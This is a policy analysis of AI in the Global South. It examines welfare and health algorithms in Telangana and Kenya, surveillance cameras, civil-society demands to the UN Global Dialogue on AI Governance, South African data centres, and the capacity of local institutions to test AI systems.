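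These arrests matter to the victims, but they do not show that crime fell. Police would have caught some of the fugitives anyway, and the officers watching screens might have prevented more crime on patrol. The critics' evidence has similar gaps. The IDS researchers found "no compelling evidence" that the African systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime, which may mean only that nobody has evaluated them properly. Unwanted Witness points out that crime in Kenya rose after Huawei installed its cameras, but without a comparison, we can't tell whether it would have risen more if the cameras hadn't been there.

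In 2019 Eric Piza and colleagues combined 40 years of studies, mostly British and American, that compared places with and without ordinary cameras. They found that cameras reduced crime by about 13%, with the strongest effect in car parks and no clear effect on violent crime. Santiago Gómez, Daniel Mejía and Santiago Tobón found that new cameras in Medellín, Colombia, reduced crime without moving it to nearby streets. The police had no extra staff to watch the screens, so the cameras seem to have worked by deterring people.

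The cameras that deterred crime in these studies were ordinary ones, so the findings give no reason to add facial recognition. A city could test whether facial recognition deters more crime by switching it on in randomly chosen districts first and comparing crime there with the rest. Until it runs such a test, the city is asking residents to give up privacy for a benefit it has not measured.

### Is "imported" the right word?

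The word "imported" fits surveillance systems in much of Africa, where foreign companies usually provide the equipment and foreign banks often lend the money. It fits less well elsewhere. A consortium of Brazilian firms won the Smart Sampa contract, an Argentine company supplied the system in Buenos Aires, and the Delhi police bought theirs from Innefu Labs, an Indian firm.

African surveillance systems mix foreign and local work. Huawei and Hikvision have led much of Zimbabwe's surveillance rollout, according to Bulawayo24's *Zimbabwe expands AI traffic surveillance*, but NewsDay refers questions about its technical design to the University of Zimbabwe's computer science department. In Bulawayo, the police run their cameras with a business association and a local security company, according to ID Tech.

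Where a system comes from affects who can stop it. Wakabi wants exporting countries and donors to control the sale and financing of these tools more strictly. Such controls might have affected Uganda's purchase, which needed a Chinese supplier and a British lender. They would not apply to Innefu's sale to the Delhi police, which only Indian courts and lawmakers can restrain.

Foreign pressure can also come too late to stop the use of a surveillance system. After the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei in 2019, Uganda turned to a Ugandan company, Dealan Associates, to maintain its cameras, and the police kept using them.

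## Automated decisions in welfare, credit and health

In 2016, the Indian state of Telangana acquired a computer system called Samagra Vedika to profile people of interest to the Hyderabad police. The same year, the state began using it to check who qualified for subsidised food. By 2018 it served most of Telangana's welfare schemes, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024).

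### How a mistake becomes a refusal

Software can assess people only from the records it has. A street trader who rents a room by the week has hardly any of the records that a salaried worker has, such as payslips, tax returns and a registered address. An office that wants to know her income must estimate it from proxies, such as her roof or her phone, or look for her in databases that other departments built for other purposes. Proxies mislead when a poor family owns something that richer families usually own, and database searches mislead when two people have similar names or two clerks write the same address differently.

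The office also has to decide whether to keep paying while somebody checks a problem the software has found. If it keeps paying, a mistake costs the state a little money, but if it stops, a mistake takes away a family's food. That loss can become permanent if the family also gets no reason and no workable appeal, as in the invented food-allowance example.

Biased data, model error and bad service design need different remedies, though most failures combine them. If a survey reached too few poor households, the government needs a better survey. If the model produces wrong results even from good data, engineers have to change the method. If the office acts on every result without warning anyone, it needs notices, human checks and appeals.

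Bias can also go unmeasured. A surname often reveals caste in India, so software can treat castes differently even if nobody enters caste as a variable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that no system in use in India has performance figures by caste. Collecting these figures would be risky, because it would require a list of people's castes that someone could misuse.

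### Ration cards in Telangana

Telangana gives food cards to low-income families that own no four-wheeled vehicle or business and have no member in a regular job. The Samagra Vedika system searches up to 30 government databases for evidence that an applicant doesn't meet one of these conditions. It uses machine learning to match records that appear to belong to the same person. If a record is a close enough match and shows that the family doesn't meet a condition, the system marks the family as ineligible.

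Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her card in 2016. Officials took four years to process her renewal application, then rejected it in 2021 because the family supposedly owned a car. The system had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With help from Masood's organisation, she found the car's registration number and its real owner. The officials then accepted that the software was wrong, but told her her family earned too much, which was also untrue. The couple had been entitled to up to 12 kilograms of rice a month at one rupee per kilogram. At the market price of about 40 rupees, that much rice cost them roughly 470 rupees ($5.60) more each month.

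The model confused names, but this error led to years without cheap rice because of how the service was designed. Officials had to supply reasons and evidence to overrule the software, while agreeing with it took no effort. The state also cancelled cards without notice.

Masood took the matter to India's Supreme Court. His lawyer argued that the state had cancelled cards based on an algorithm without hearing the families, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. In April 2022 the court ordered officials to check the cancelled cards in the field. About 492,000 families applied, and by July officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The state had said that the system attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases.

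The 7.5% doesn't measure the software's error rate, because it leaves out families who had moved away or given up and may include some who had become poorer since losing their cards. The state's own officials also made the new decisions. If they approved the remaining applications at the same rate, about 37,000 families would get their cards back. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, but some were cancelled before the software was used, and others probably were duplicates or belonged to people who had died.

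Outsiders have not been able to find the true rate. The state refused to release the code because the developer, Posidex, had rights over it, and Amnesty International (2024) tried to audit the system but could not get the access it needed.

The state later changed how it issues cards. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that it was still using Samagra Vedika for new applications in January 2024. A year later, the state drew up a list of 668,000 eligible families from a household survey and invited objections at village and neighbourhood meetings, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana govt to begin ration card distribution from March 1*. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reported that officials also visited applicants at home, though they still looked up vehicles and electricity bills.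 The number of cards rose from about 9 million to 10.5 million by April 2026, according to Telangana's Food and Civil Supplies Department (2026).

A campaign group in Telangana now makes the opposite complaint. It objects in Hyderabad Mail's *Forum flags Telangana free rice distribution* that about 85% of families receive free rice and that the state is ignoring its own income limits. A state that gives rice to almost everyone will wrongly refuse few people, but it also pays for rice that many families could afford to buy. None of these reports shows whether the state still uses the software.

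### Health premiums in Kenya

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced the national health insurer in October 2024. Every household must now register and pay 2.75% of its income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. But 83% of workers are in the informal economy, and the government has no reliable record of what they earn. SHA therefore estimates their income from their answers to questions about their toilet, roof, radio and other details. Economists call this a proxy means test, and many countries use one to choose who receives benefits.

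The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports rebuilt SHA's model with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. SHA at first ignored their request for information, but an ombudsman ordered it to reply. SHA then disclosed 43 variables and the type of formula, but not the variables' weights. The journalists estimated the weights from the same 2021 survey of 17,000 households that SHA had used, and tested the model on households they had set aside. The model overestimated the incomes of 80% of the poorest households and got 16% right. It underestimated the incomes of more than 60% of the richest. SHA's real system may differ somewhat from this reconstruction.

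Much of the error comes from linear regression, the method behind the formula, and would occur even if everyone answered truthfully. When a model has incomplete information about households, regression pulls its estimates toward the average. The model explained 46% of the variation in consumption among rural households and 66% among urban ones. Because it works with logarithms, a rural household that consumes a fraction *f* of the typical amount receives, on average, an estimate of about *f* to the power of 0.46. A rural household at a quarter of the typical level is estimated at about 53% of that level, so its bill is about twice what it should be. One at four times the typical level is estimated at only 1.9 times, so it pays less than half its share.

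IDinsight, a consultancy that SHA hired to evaluate the model, warned just before the launch that the model's survey data included too many middle-income households and too few from the poorest areas. The data was also out of date after several economic shocks. IDinsight proposed changes that it expected to improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. When the journalists tested those changes, the share of households placed in the right income band fell from 54% to 47%.

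The government also chose to risk overcharging the poor rather than undercharging the rich. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told reporters for Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) that the designers could not avoid both errors. He said a rich person who received a low bill would "never own up", whereas a poor person with a high bill could appeal. This makes sense only if poor people can appeal easily. A mother with children to feed may not have the bus fare to contest a bill, and she can hardly show what is wrong with a formula whose weights SHA has not published.

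Even if SHA's model measured every household's income accurately, the system would still be unfair to the poorest because of the minimum payment of 300 shillings. That is 2.75% of an income of about 10,900 shillings but 6% of an income of 5,000 shillings. Parliament or the ministry could change the minimum without changing the software.

SHA defends the test as fair. It says it assesses 92% of informal households at 850 shillings a month or less (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). It also points out that contributions under the old insurer took up to 5% of an informal worker's income and as little as 0.17% of a high earner's (Bosire, *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*). That is a good argument for charging by income, but a bill below 850 shillings can still be far too high for the family that receives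 it. A community health volunteer in Nairobi told Africa Uncensored that most of the people she registers are asked for 650 shillings, which for the poorest is a tenth of their income or more. The old flat fee was 500 shillings, and informal workers could choose not to join.

Most informal-sector members do not seem to be paying. Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) cites SHA's figures for the end of March 2026, when it had 12.6 million members from the informal sector, 4.2 million from the formal sector and only 4.78 million active contributors in total. If employers deduct contributions for nearly all formal workers, only about 600,000 informal members, or one in 20, pay. People who have not paid risk a large bill or being turned away when they fall ill. High premiums are unlikely to be the only reason people don't pay, because some distrust the new authority and others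 probably wait until they are sick. As of late November 2026, Kenya was still using the means test, which SHA says it will refine as it collects more data.

### Predicted pregnancies in Salta

In 2018 the Argentine province of Salta and Microsoft announced a system to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Global Voices' *Decolonising AI* (2020) quotes the governor as saying that a name and address were enough to predict a pregnancy five or six years ahead. According to a Wired article in the AI Incident Database, the data covered ethnicity and living conditions but not sex education or access to contraception, and the developers claimed that 98.2% of the predictions were correct.

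Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires examined the published method. LIAA's *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019) explains that the test data contained near-copies of records used to train the model, so the 98.2% is weak evidence of how the system would do with new girls. The researchers also suspected that the records were incomplete, because families may hide a teenager's pregnancy. And the data described pregnancies that had already happened, which is a poor basis for a forecast years ahead.

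It is unclear what help, if any, the province offered the girls the software picked out, or whether it refused help to anyone else. Salta is therefore weaker evidence of wrongful exclusion than Telangana or Kenya. Feminist critics objected mainly to the profiling, in which a government labelled girls from poor families as future problems. The case also shows how a prediction can distract from a simpler remedy, since Salta could have offered contraception and sex education to every teenager.

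### Credit for informal workers

Lenders also lack records on street traders and farm workers who apply for loans. Some use mobile-phone and payment data instead, which lets them lend to people whom a bank would turn away. But a lender still has a reason to refuse many people who would repay. Suppose it earns $10 on each $100 loan that a customer repays and loses $100 on each default. It will lose money on any group in which more than about 9% default. If 12% of street traders would default and the lender cannot tell which ones, it will refuse them all, including the 88% who would have repaid.

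The model in this example need not contain error or prejudice. Better data could help the lender find the 88%, though the traders would lose some privacy. The lender will learn little from its own experience, because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### When "AI" is a loose label

Some of the worst cases involve little artificial intelligence. Haryana, another Indian state, stopped thousands of people's pensions because its family database wrongly listed them as dead, according to The Reporters' Collective. A clerk following the same list would have stopped the same pensions. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes a public-works scheme in which labourers go unpaid unless an app receives two photographs of them a day. Kenya's formula uses only addition and multiplication, so a person could calculate a premium by hand.

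People who lose a pension have no reason to care how sophisticated the software was, but the definition of AI matters when governments write laws. A law limited to advanced AI would do nothing for Haryana's pensioners, while one that covers every spreadsheet would be hard to enforce. If governments had to give notice, reasons and a chance to appeal before stopping a benefit, people would be protected whether software or a clerk made the decision, and the law would not need to define AI.

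### Language models in place of professionals

People also use chatbots when they cannot afford or find a professional. For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and practitioners in 24 countries about language models in law, journalism and education. Practitioners in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious work than those in Europe, North America and Oceania did, and were generally positive about the results. Where institutions were overstretched, people had begun to use language models in place of lawyers, teachers and journalists.

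In Singapore's small claims tribunals, where people appear without lawyers, a chatbot explains how to file documents. The chatbot is free, but wrong advice could make a claimant lose her case. In South Africa, journalists use a language model to write routine match reports and spend the time on longer stories. A teacher in Mexico had students ask ChatGPT physics questions and then check its answers. Other Mexican schools have only one computer, so their students get neither the benefits nor the risks.

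These interviews are evidence against the view that people in the South mainly experience AI as something done to them. They also show why the same error can do more damage there. A claimant who asks a model for a summary because she has no lawyer usually cannot spot a mistake that a lawyer in London would usually catch. Yet none of the companies Popken and Raman spoke to said they had evaluated harms across many countries at once.

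The study has limits. People who use language models at work may like them more than people who tried them and stopped, and nobody checked whether clients or students were better off. Several of the examples come from Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are richer than most of Europe, so they are weak evidence about village schools or rural courts.

### Better than a corrupt official?

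Supporters of automated welfare have serious arguments about corruption and coverage. Jayesh Ranjan, the official in charge of information technology in Telangana, told reporters that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. In a survey of 480 pension recipients in the state, 32 were ineligible by their own account, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit of Direct Benefit Transfer Scheme 'Aasara Pensions in Telangana'*. In Kenya, only about a quarter of people had any health cover by 2023, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026), so going back to the old insurer would not help most of the poor.

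Error rates alone don't show whether a proxy means test is worse than other ways of choosing recipients. The social-policy specialist Stephen Kidd tested proxy means tests in Indonesia and Rwanda and found error rates of 82% and 90% in identifying the intended recipients, according to iAfrica. These rates are very high, but village chiefs might have chosen recipients even less accurately. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it did not compare Kenya's test with any alternative.

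A government could compare ways of allocating a benefit by assigning districts to them at random. Some districts would use the software, some would rely on officials or village meetings, and others would give the benefit to everyone. Researchers would visit a sample of households in each district to establish who was poor. They would then count wrongful refusals, payments to ineligible people and bribes, and measure how long mistakes took to correct. Comparison with the districts that paid everyone would show how much money the sorting saves.

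Nobody has published such a comparison for Samagra Vedika or SHA, but economists have run similar experiments elsewhere. Vivi Alatas and colleagues compared a proxy means test with village meetings in 640 Indonesian communities. The test misclassified about 30% of households and the meetings about 33%, but villagers were much happier with the meetings. The researchers found no sign that local elites took the money for themselves. The test's small advantage in accuracy was perhaps not enough to justify the resentment.

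Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran two large experiments on identity checks in India. In Andhra Pradesh, which then included Telangana, biometric payment cards reduced theft and got money to people faster, and people without a card could still be paid the old way. In Jharkhand, the state required people to pass a biometric check before collecting their food. Theft did not fall measurably, and households that had not linked an identity number to their ration card lost about a tenth of their benefits. Neither experiment tested software that judges eligibility, but they suggest that biometric checks can reduce theft if people who fail them still get their benefits, and can otherwise deprive poor people of food.

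## What the coalitions demand and whom they speak for

Bismillah Bee fought one ration office and the Nairobi moderators are fighting one group of companies, but the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance want rules that would apply across borders. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), released on 3 July, addresses five demands to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva three days later.

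The Dialogue cannot make law. It ends with a summary by its co-chairs, so to take effect each demand would need a treaty, a national law or a budget from elsewhere.

### The five demands

The coalitions first want an end to "AI extractivism", by which they mean taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South while a few companies keep the wealth and power. In the full text, published by CIPESA (2026), they ask for a global minimum standard for dignified work and for the precautionary principle, under which a regulator may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. Strong versions of the principle require the developer to show that a product is safe.

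In its own submission to the UN, the Global Digital Justice Forum had already described an independent body that would require a risk assessment before the release of any high-risk system and audit the supply chain afterwards. Both companies and public agencies would have to answer to it. The Forum does not explain who would run this body or what it could do if a company refused to cooperate.

The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities would mainly bind rich governments, which would have to pay for AI infrastructure and models that people in the South design and run. In climate law, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle by setting numerical emission limits for industrialised countries only. Governments have no agreed unit for responsibility in AI comparable to the tonnes they use to measure emissions.

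If each government contributed to a fund in proportion to the data-centre capacity on its territory, South Africa would pay more than any other African country, even for data centres that American companies own. It hosts 70% of Africa's capacity, according to President Cyril Ramaphosa (Magome and Gumede, 2026, *Civil rights groups urge a halt to South Africa data centers boom*). If contributions depended on who owned the capacity instead, the United States would owe most of the money, but it is unlikely to sign such an agreement.

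The coalitions want governments to end corporate impunity by adopting a UN treaty on transnational corporations and human rights, which a working group has been negotiating since 2015. Countries that ratified it would have to hold companies liable for abuses in their supply chains. The coalitions also want the text to cover data and AI explicitly. The Kenyan moderators spent years establishing that they could sue Meta, a question such a treaty could settle in advance, at least in the countries that joined. In 2014, the United States and the EU members of the Human Rights Council voted against starting the negotiations.

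The coalitions demand a global moratorium on selling or using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. They give remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons as examples. A moratorium on use would apply to police forces as well as vendors, so it would cover cases that export controls miss, such as the Delhi police buying facial recognition from an Indian firm. But governments would have to agree to it, and many have recently bought these systems.

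The coalitions' demand on data largely concerns trade rules. Some trade agreements bar governments from restricting the movement of data across borders or requiring companies to store it locally. The coalitions want international rules to recognise "development sovereignty", so that a government could set conditions when a foreign company exports data, such as hospital scans, to train a model.

The coalitions also want communities to have rights over data that doesn't identify individuals. A company that collects soil and harvest readings from every farm in a district may hold no personal details and still know what the district's crop is worth before the farmers do. Ordinary data-protection law gives the farmers few grounds to object. The coalitions would let the community control how others reuse the readings, but someone has to decide on its behalf, and neither a district nor the speakers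 of a language have an obvious representative.

Finally, the coalitions want a global public facility for computing power, a "CERN for AI". CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva where scientists from many countries share machines that few countries could afford alone, and its member states pay according to national income. The AI version would be a network of research centres around a central hub, open to researchers from developing countries. A university in Dakar could train a medical model in Wolof without renting computers from Amazon. The network would still depend on the few companies that make the chips.

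### What the Alliance would ask of a test

The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* makes more technical requests. It calls for compulsory assessments of a system's effects on privacy and human rights before deployment, and for institutions in developing countries to evaluate systems before governments use them in areas such as welfare, health and policing. It also calls for anyone who claims that a system is safe to publish the test conditions, the known limitations and separate failure rates by language, gender and other relevant characteristics.

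The cases in Argentina and India show why test conditions matter. Researchers in Buenos Aires could explain what was wrong with Salta's claim of 98.2% accuracy because the developers had published their method. Nobody could do the same in Telangana, where the state kept the code secret.

An audit achieves little if nobody has to act on it. IDinsight warned Kenya's health authority about weaknesses in its survey data just before the launch, and the authority launched anyway. The Alliance asks for independent audits and for remedies afterwards, but it doesn't explicitly ask for auditors to have the power to delay a launch. That power might have helped Kenyans more.

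Measuring a separate failure rate for each group also requires much larger tests. If a model fails about 2% of the time, estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 questions per group. Ten languages and two genders make 20 groups, or about 15,000 questions, and someone has to write or check them in all ten languages. The Alliance wants dedicated funding for this kind of work. Without it, a rule requiring publication of these rates would probably produce figures too imprecise to use.

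### Economic justice and human rights

The two coalitions agree on many remedies but explain the problem differently. The Forum argues that AI governance "cannot be disembedded from global governance for structural justice". It blames trade, tax and patent law for letting companies take wealth out of the South, and points out that no international tax regime covers digital companies. Even an excellent audit of a welfare system would not change those laws or create such a regime.

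The Alliance also wants to redistribute power, but it mostly asks for safeguards that a court or data-protection authority could apply. Many human-rights lawyers could accept American and Chinese companies owning nearly all the world's AI if those companies respected everyone's rights, but the Forum could not.

They also differ over how tightly to bind governments and companies. The Forum considers voluntary safety commitments a failure and wants binding standards instead. The Alliance wants compulsory assessments and moratoriums too, but would pursue much of the work through existing bodies such as the Internet Governance Forum, where participants discuss policy without adopting binding rules. They differ partly because the questionnaire asked about "voluntary cooperation" between the 2026 and 2027 meetings.

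Their lists differ even on moratoriums. The Alliance includes systems for making intimate deepfakes without the victim's consent. A moratorium is an odd choice for these, because it ends once a government meets the conditions, and no safeguard would make such images acceptable. The Forum's submission makes a clearer distinction by proposing to suspend high-risk systems until safeguards exist and prohibit those that can never comply with human-rights law.

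The Forum opposes giving companies equal standing with governments, but it asked the UN to reserve at least half the speaking time at the Dialogue for non-governmental participants. Unless the rule excluded companies, they would benefit too, and they can afford to send more people.

### aiKhona and South Africa's data centres

Public computing power needs buildings, electricity and often water for cooling, and the coalitions want the AI industry to use less of all three. South Africans are already arguing about this. The country has more than 60 data centres with a disclosed capacity of about 500 megawatts, equal to over a quarter of Cape Town's peak electricity demand, according to Foxglove's *Civil society calls on Human Rights Commission to investigate*. Developers plan a 360-megawatt campus in Cape Town and a 200-megawatt one north of Johannesburg, according to *South Africa needs data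 centres, but not without transparency* (McCrindle, 2026). Together they would exceed the current disclosed total, and the Cape Town campus alone would equal at least 18% of the city's peak demand.

Civil society groups disagree about how to respond to new data centres in South Africa. McCrindle explains that Article One and the Centre for Human Rights do not oppose data centres, but have asked the South African Human Rights Commission to recommend a pause on huge new projects. SAFCEI, a faith-based environmental group, opposes two Cape Town projects altogether in its *Statement opposing the development of two giant data centres in Cape Town*. *Cape Town Groups File Legal Challenge Against Equinix Data Centres* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that other groups have challenged two centres proposed by the American company Equinix and want a national moratorium.

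South Africa's government wants more data centres. In November 2026 Ramaphosa took eight ministers to Silicon Valley, and Tlhabi (2026) said in *Beyond photo ops* that the president owed the public an explanation for the size of the delegation. Ramaphosa offered American companies the sites of ageing power stations, according to TechCentral's *Ramaphosa pitches ageing power stations as AI data centre sites* (2026). South Africa had no national AI policy when he made the offer. Whitehead (2026) reported in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* that the government had withdrawn its draft policy because it contained invented references, and that the new version may not appear until March 2027.

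While he was away, trade unionists and community representatives met on 16 and 17 November in the old Women's Jail on Constitution Hill in Johannesburg to ask who bears the burden of the country's AI future. They called the meeting an alternative AI *indaba*, a South African word for a conference, and named it aiKhona, apparently a play on an emphatic South African "no".

Three days after the meeting began, Daily Maverick published their open letter to the president, *Dear Mr President, the alternative AI Indaba wants a word* (2026). The writers listed questions for him to put to the technology companies and others for him to answer himself, in the context of unequal access to water and electricity and a shortage of decent work. They began by reminding him that organised labour had joined his previous delegation to the United States, in May 2025, when the president of the union federation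 Cosatu spoke in the Oval Office.

The unions still have at least one channel. In September, South Africa's official forum for government, business and labour took up AI as a summit theme, which *Labour Gets a Formal Seat on AI* (Whitehead, 2026) describes as giving organised labour a formal seat. Ramaphosa is also concerned with more than growth. Also in September, he asked the BRICS group of emerging economies to set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI (*Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements, Echoing Developers*, allAfrica, 2026). In California, he urged South Africans to develop their own AI (*Ramaphosa urges South Africa to build home-grown tech during Silicon Valley visit*, Sokutu, 2026).

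His case for data centres is reasonable but incomplete. They bring investment and may give local companies faster service. But a finished data centre employs few people for its size, and hosting an American company's computers gives South African researchers no right to use them. A government that wanted both growth and some of what the coalitions ask for could make planning permission conditional on new power generation, published water use and a share of computing time for universities. Developers might then go elsewhere, as Meta's moderation work did, but they could not move a data centre already built.

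### What governments want from the same talks

The South Centre gave the Dialogue seven priorities based on its view of AI as a development issue. It wants governments to treat national training data as a sovereign resource and to set up a Global Fund on AI. It also wants technology transfer to be compulsory and developing countries to help write safety approaches and evaluation methods. The South Centre and the coalitions could agree on much about money, data and computing power.

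The South Centre's statement mentions effects on workers and asks for a just transition, but it does not call for a moratorium or company liability, or mention human rights. It wants countries to keep "policy space", meaning freedom to choose their own rules. A rights group demanding a stricter law can use that freedom, but so can a police ministry trying to avoid one.

Some of the coalitions' demands are therefore much more likely to be met than others. Governments support those that would bring them money or authority, but few support the moratorium, which would restrain them. Negotiators could easily accept a fund and a phrase about data sovereignty, drop the moratorium and describe the result as a victory for the South.

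### Do the demands fit together?

The conflict between computing power and extraction depends on scale. The Forum favours "frugal" AI, meaning smaller models for particular local needs. A public network for such models could use far less power than the campuses planned near Cape Town, but it could not train models to rival the largest American ones. The coalitions must choose between a modest network and full technological independence, and the joint statement leaves that choice open.

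Strict rules could also hurt the local companies that the coalitions want to encourage. If an assessment cost $200,000, a company with revenue of $10 billion could easily afford it, but a start-up in Kampala might spend its whole budget on it. Exempting small companies on the grounds of differentiated responsibilities would be a mistake in welfare or policing, where a local supplier can do as much damage as a foreign one. Telangana's matching software, for example, came from an Indian developer. It would be safer to assess systems according to their use and pay for small companies' assessments with public money.

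Data sovereignty is the hardest demand to reconcile with the others. It could stop a foreign company from taking a country's health records without permission, but it could also give a government legal cover for combining those records with police files. The joint statement pairs the demand with strong personal data protection, which works only where the data-protection authority can refuse a minister's request.

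The Forum's whole programme would also need the consent of the countries it criticises. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an estimate that American language models received about 93% of visits to the main platforms in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6%. Lean adds that the US government is pursuing deregulation to keep its lead. China talks more about sharing the benefits of AI, but it sells many of the surveillance systems that the moratorium would stop.

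Several of the Alliance's requests don't require consent from Washington or Beijing. A health ministry can refuse to buy a system unless the vendor publishes how often it fails in the languages local patients speak. If ten ministries wrote the same clause into their contracts, vendors would have a reason to comply. Ministries could begin next year, though this would not address patents or taxes.

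### Whom the groups represent

The joint statement ends with a claim about what the current course of AI is doing for "the majority" and what would do justice to "the people of the South", but nobody elected the coalitions to make it. Their members are organisations, and people who can attend international meetings and write submissions in English are probably more urban and better educated than most of the people they write about.

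The coalitions' language can also be an obstacle. *'We Were Never Consulted'* (Scott, 2026) reports that Michael Hoffmeester, a community leader who lives near a proposed data centre in Cape Town, said he could not explain the project to his neighbours because the information about it was too technical. He might have the same trouble with the coalitions' own terms, such as "regenerative" infrastructure and the "non-personal data commons".

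Turnout gives only a rough idea of support. About 70 people attended the meeting where Hoffmeester spoke. In October, about 60 people from 13 organisations picketed in Cape Town over housing and safety as well as data centres (Chiya and Van Wyk, 2026, *Activists picket outside Cape Town Civic Centre*). Both numbers are small for a large city. But the Human Rights Commission received more than 250 submissions on data centres, according to Magome and Gumede, and an appeal by residents has temporarily halted the rezoning of one site.

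Northern funding raises another doubt about whom the coalitions speak for. The Global Center on AI Governance launched its Global Index on Responsible AI with money from the Canadian government, Canada's development research agency and the British foreign ministry. Britain thus helped pay for work that widens the meaning of AI safety while its own institute concentrated on frontier models. Donors can influence research by choosing which topics to fund, and groups that depend on them may learn to write about the topics they favour, though this funding does not show that a donor dictated any conclusion. Without foreign money, many of these organisations would have to seek funding from the governments and companies they investigate.

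Public opinion could be the most direct challenge to the idea that the coalitions speak for people in their countries. Popken and Raman interviewed practitioners in the Global South, who were generally positive about using language models in their work. If most people in these countries feel the same way about AI, the coalitions' grim tone may not reflect public opinion.

But lawyers, journalists and teachers who already use the models cannot represent the public either, just as the coalitions cannot. A fair opinion survey would also have to reach people without internet access, who probably include many of the people welfare software harms.

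People can also trust AI in general and still be angry about a particular use of it. A widow in Hyderabad may like the chatbot that helps her grandson with his homework and still want her ration card back. The popularity of Smart Sampa in São Paulo is a more serious problem for the campaigners, because many residents there support the use of AI that the moratorium would suspend.

How much it matters whom a coalition represents depends on what it demands. If police cameras lead to a man's wrongful arrest, he has a right to a remedy even if 90% of his city likes the cameras, and a group that takes up his case need not represent the city. But the people who will live with the results should decide whether to spend public money on computing power or clinics, and how much water a data centre may use. On those questions, a coalition can offer evidence and arguments but has no special authority.

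The groups reply that the existing forums represent people in the South even less. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI for Good [Appearance?]* found that industry supplied 45.1% of the representatives at the UN's AI for Good summit in 2025 and civil society 3.7%. Governments have a stronger formal claim to represent people than either, but a government that used cameras to find protesters can hardly represent them.

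The Forum also admits that important voices are missing, naming Indigenous peoples, small food producers and labour movements. It asks for travel money and for a civil-society representative to help draft the Dialogue's summary. Some links to such groups already exist. According to Business Report (2026), a South African working group invited Joan Kinyua, a former data labeller who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, to its May meeting on the withdrawn AI policy.

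The Forum asked the UN to record disagreements as well as agreements in the summary, so that the dominant view would not hide the others. The coalitions could do the same in their joint statements by showing which members want data centres and which want to stop them. The statements would be less tidy, but governments and residents could learn more from them.

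## Building the capacity to test AI systems locally

The Global South Alliance wants institutions in developing countries to evaluate AI systems before governments use them for welfare, health or policing. For example, to find out whether a chatbot for pregnant women was safe in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, the country's health ministry would need access to the model, computing power, local test questions, trained people, long-term funding and someone required to act on the result.

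### What a local test needs

Anyone with an account can send a chatbot questions and count the dangerous answers. But testers often have to look inside the model to find out why it fails, and they need access before release to prevent harm. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. None of the benchmarking projects among them recorded access to an unreleased model or to the inside of a proprietary one. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but Tech Policy Press points out that these companies then choose their own evaluators.

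Computing power can be a smaller obstacle than it seems. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors for a study of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. But large models need far more, and Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. The University of Cape Town plans to share processors with other African universities, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026).

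A test translated from English may include the wrong questions. Tuberculosis is common in India, for example, but a health test written for Americans may have hardly any questions about it. When Microsoft Research and its partners built Samiksha, an Indian set of tests, they asked community health workers which words people use and how long an answer they want.

Native speakers also have to check the scoring, because the software that marks a model's answers makes mistakes. In a joint exercise by the international network of safety institutes in July 2025, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. They generally disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A scorer that misjudges one answer in four can report a 25% failure rate for a model that never failed.

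Testers need funding that lasts for years, because a company can update its model the week after a test. All 12 African projects ran on temporary resources. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, relied on grants and computing credits from five sources.

Even with all this, a test can be useless if nobody has to act on it, as happened with Kenya's health premiums.

### Who controls the tests

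Adan and colleagues argue that people can take part in a test without having any control over it. Their framework covers four things:

- power, meaning who designs the test and who controls the computers, data and model access;
- access, meaning the terms on which evaluators can use these resources;
- adequacy, meaning whether the test is rigorous and suits the place it is about;
- independence, meaning whether evaluators can choose, run, publish and repeat tests without anyone else's approval.

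Three researchers applied the framework by reading the public documents on each African project and assigning labels, such as "minimal" or "partial" independence, rather than scoring countries. In four projects, outsiders controlled the resources and all or most of the design. In five, Africans led the design but didn't control the resources needed to run tests. Only two projects reached high independence, Sunbird's and a South African one on the sentiment of tweets, and neither tested the safety of a chatbot.

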